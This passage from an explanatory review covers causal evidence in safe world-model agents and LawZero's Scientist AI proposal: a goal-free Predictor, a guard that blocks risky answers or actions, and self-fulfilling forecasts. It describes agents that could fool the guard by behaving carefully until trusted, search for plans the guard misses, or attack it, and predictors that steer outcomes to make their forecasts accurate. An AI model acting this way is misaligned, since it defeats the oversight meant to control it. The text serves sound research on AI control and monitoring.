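They use a separate scale to record how far the outcome reaches: the model's predictions, the choice of plan, the agent's behaviour, or sustained operation. Neither scale measures quality.

By these definitions, SafeDreamer's result against PPO in MetaDrive is E3 evidence about behaviour. Removing reconstruction from its world model gives E1 evidence about behaviour but none about interventions. None of the four world-model systems has evidence from sustained operation. Wang and colleagues find few studies in the field that trace a prediction through to its consequences.

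A direct test would count violations under three models that differ only in how they treat actions, with the same data, network size, planner and budget. The first model would be descriptive, the second would take the action as an input, and the third would also correct for confounding. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observed that safe reinforcement learning methods seldom consider causality explicitly.

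The closest evidence is an ablation in *SafeDojo* that varied the inputs to the networks that score progress and predict contact. The share of runs that succeeded safely was 36% when the networks received only the predicted future, 48% when they received the current latent state and the proposed action, and 50% when they received all three. However, the world model had already used the action to predict the future, so even the first version depended on the action indirectly. The ablation also covered only one task, apparently with 50 runs per version, so the 12-point gap between the first two versions could easily be due to chance.

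*PIGDreamer* (Huang, 2025) gives a safe world-model agent information during training that it won't have once deployed, and reports better safety and performance than existing methods. This addresses what the agent can't see, but the paper doesn't compare ways of treating actions.

The standard benchmarks are also unlikely to show a benefit from causal correction. SafeDreamer, SPOWL and the hierarchical method learn from their own actions, and by Schulte and Poupart's argument, such data are not confounded, so there would be nothing to correct. A useful test would train a model on records of drivers or doctors who had information the model lacks, then measure the harm when a planner chooses the actions.

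## A predictor kept apart from the agent that acts

A planner with a limit on harm will still pursue a harmful plan if its model underestimates the harm. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, wants to train a predictor with no goals of its own and use it to check what agents propose to do. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call this system Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*.

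The predictor has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is correct. The theories are statements in ordinary or formal language, unlike the latent states of a robot's world model. The inference machine keeps no memory between questions.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world. Scientist AI is meant to have intelligence but no goals, and its only action is to report probabilities. A chess program has a goal because it selects moves that help it win, whereas a weather model forecasts rain or sun without trying to bring about either.

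### Facts and things people said

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn the proposal into a formal argument. Their Predictor takes a statement, y, and some context, x, and outputs an estimate, Q(y | x), of the Bayesian posterior

P(y | x, data).

This is the probability that follows from a fixed set of training data and a prior (starting beliefs) that favours simple causal theories.

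A system trained to continue human text learns to imitate the writers, including their lies and their wish to survive. To avoid this, the researchers would first label the data. They would treat direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts, and everything else as something someone said. For example, the data would record that the claim "the Earth constantly accelerates upward" appears in the Flat Earth Society's FAQ. The truth of the claim would be a hidden variable, and the Predictor would have to estimate the probability that it is true as part of explaining why someone wrote it.

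Suppose that one in five food supplements works. Makers advertise 95% of those that work and 90% of those that don't. An advertisement then raises the probability that a supplement works from 20% to only 21%, no matter how often the advertisement appears in the data.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

A predictor could also become more accurate by changing the world to match its predictions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose. If training rewarded a predictor for accuracy after its release, it could learn to do something similar.

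The 2026 paper therefore requires training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that the Predictor learns from a fixed dataset and developers may not reward or select a version because of what its answers cause. The Predictor can still learn to predict those consequences. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Bengio said that training must also exclude effects that the system merely anticipates, such as the reduction in its own future errors that a biased forecast would bring. This is a strict rule for a company, which could not choose its next version because users liked the last one's answers.

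The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too far even with a guard checking its answers:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group of randomly initialised networks with similar training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous networks in such a group.

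Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guard for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, and the researchers offer the figure only as an illustration. But if a single fault with a 1% chance of arising caused all the errors, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 1%. Networks make errors with a shared cause, as with the car in the slippery zone.

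They expect C to be modest because nothing in training rewards harm. That premise matters more than the rarity of dangerous networks, since training can make rare behavior common. Bengio estimates that a random Go player has about a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of making 100 good moves in a row, yet trained programs do this routinely because training rewards winning. If R were 10⁻⁵⁰ and C were 10⁴⁰, the theorem would limit the danger to 10⁻¹⁰. If C were 10⁵⁰, the limit would be 1, which guarantees nothing. The researchers acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

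### Estimating harm before allowing an action

The guard in the 2026 paper checks the Predictor's own answers before releasing them. Let H be a harmful event that the designers have specified and q the answer. The guard calculates

added risk = log-odds of H given do(release q) − log-odds of H given do(release nothing),

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). It withholds the answer if the added risk reaches a threshold, α.

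In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and the guard estimates a 30% chance of harm if the user sees that number. If the chance of harm without an answer is 1%, the added risk is about 3.7, and the guard would withhold the answer for any threshold α below that.

The guard measures risk in log-odds, which makes it sensitive to rare disasters. An increase from one in a million to ten in a million counts as much as one from 1% to about 9%. But small increases can add up. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds by 0.05, a 0.1% chance of harm would become 13%. The theorem limits the total added risk, but Bengio and colleagues must separately assume that a perfectly accurate Predictor with this guard would stay within the limit.

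LawZero also wants to guard other AI systems. The 2025 paper describes three steps:

1. The guard considers every plausible interpretation of a safety rule.
2. It estimates the probability that the agent's proposed action would violate at least one of them.
3. It blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the guard would analyse another system's history as well as its actions. The paper covers this use only briefly, but notes that the agent needs a safe default when the guard blocks an action.

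### When a proposal is evidence

As in the prize-and-frog example, the do() in the formula is there to keep the Predictor from treating its own answer as a clue about the world. Bengio and colleagues, citing Ortega and colleagues, require that releasing an answer change only the Predictor's beliefs about the future, not those about the past.

An action proposed by another agent is more complicated, because the agent may know something the guard doesn't. The 2026 paper refers to harms "caused by candidate actions", which suggests treating the action as an intervention, but it gives a formula only for released answers.

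Suppose an agent proposes deleting a folder, and half of all such folders have a backup. The chance of destroying the only copy depends on how the agent chooses:

| Agent | Proposes deletion if there is a backup | Proposes deletion if there is none | Chance of destroying the only copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, and has checked | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Has not checked | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Wants to do damage | 10% | 90% | 90% |

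A guard trained on the records of careful operators could learn the 10% figure and apply it to every agent. Ignoring who made the proposal gives 50%, which is too low for the agent that wants to do damage. The guard should treat the proposal as evidence and the deletion as an intervention:

P(harm | the agent proposes deletion, do(delete)).

If the guard thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent is careful and a 20% chance that it wants to do damage, the risk of allowing the deletion is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%. To find the added risk, the guard should compare this with the risk of blocking the deletion, given the same proposal. This calculation requires a good model of the agent, and an agent could manipulate the result by behaving carefully until the guard trusted it.

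The Predictor also has to learn the effects of actions from a fixed dataset. Given only the confounded medical records discussed earlier, a correct posterior would give some probability to both the theory that the treatment kills patients and the theory that doctors treat the sickest ones. Reporting that uncertainty is safer than confidently reporting the wrong effect, but the weight of each theory would depend partly on the prior. The formal argument depends on the assumptions that at least one of the causal theories under consideration is correct and that future events follow the same causal rules as past ones.

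### Predictions that change what they predict

A published forecast can cause the event it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing, but a 90% chance if the published forecast is 50% or more, because customers would then withdraw their money. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be accurate, so a predictor trained only for accuracy could give either one, and its forecast would affect whether the bank fails.

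The 2026 paper asks for an answer that remains correct after its release:

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)).

If several answers meet this condition, ordinary code outside the Predictor chooses among them by published rules, such as taking the one with the lowest risk of harm. The whole system still influences what happens, but people can inspect the rules it follows.

Sometimes no answer meets the condition. Suppose a road has an 80% chance of a traffic jam, but a forecast of 50% or more sends enough drivers elsewhere to cut the chance to 20%. Every published forecast is then wrong. The paper's fallback is the forecast with the smallest error, which here is about 50% and off by 30 percentage points.

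The 2025 paper suggests asking the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This gives a single forecast in each case, 5% for the bank and 80% for the road. It also leaves the predictor no way to steer events through its answer. But the road forecast becomes wrong once drivers see it.

### Turning the predictor back into an agent

Someone could repeatedly ask the Predictor what a capable agent would do next to achieve a goal, and carry out each answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this would create an agent, even if no one intended it. They propose using another copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers.

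The planner would then be searching for plans that pass the guard and, like a planner under a limit on harm, could choose one whose danger the guard had missed. In response, the 2025 paper proposes making the guard at least as capable as the agent, giving it extra time to reason about difficult cases, and lowering the threshold for blocking when its estimates are uncertain. In the talk, Bengio said that the agents must also be designed not to attack the guard, and that he had plans for this. These measures might work, but the 2026 theorem does not cover deliberate attacks on the guard or agents built on top of the Predictor.

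Another objection is that a trained network may not match the theory. The statement "X is true" could gradually come to mean "people would accept X", and the guard would then report what sounds safe. Bengio named this kind of drift when an audience member asked what was most likely to prove difficult. The proposed remedy is to make the system output the intermediate claims behind an answer and to penalise it when their probabilities are inconsistent. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network might still encode beliefs that it can't express in words.

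Companies may also prefer agents because they can run experiments, use tools and finish tasks. The researchers reply that a system can do these things even if its Predictor has no goals. Separate code could search databases or call tools, and people could run experiments that the Predictor predicts will be informative. This answers the claim that useful work requires a predictor with goals, but it doesn't show that the combination would be as fast or as cheap as an ordinary agent. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, notes that full-scale training from scratch would be expensive and that LawZero has raised about $35 million. The 2025 paper also calls for regulation and international treaties, since a safer design doesn't stop others from building dangerous agents.

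### What remains untested

As of late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page lists no test results for the Predictor or a guard built on it. The case for Scientist AI therefore rests on argument, including the claims that the labelled data will teach the intended meanings and that C and R are small. The experiments with robot safety filters show that a learned predictor can prevent some failures, but those filters checked for a few specified physical failures and did not have to judge another agent's motives.

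According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guard that companies can attach to existing models. The 2025 paper proposes building the first version by adapting an existing language model. The 2026 argument assumes a Predictor that was not built from a language model, so its theorem would not cover that version. Bengio and colleagues suggest that experiments with adapted language models could still provide evidence about whether the approach improves safety and accuracy.

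They also propose testing the theorem's assumptions directly by training many networks, grouping them by loss and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would support it only weakly, because networks as rare as the theory predicts would almost never appear in a sample.
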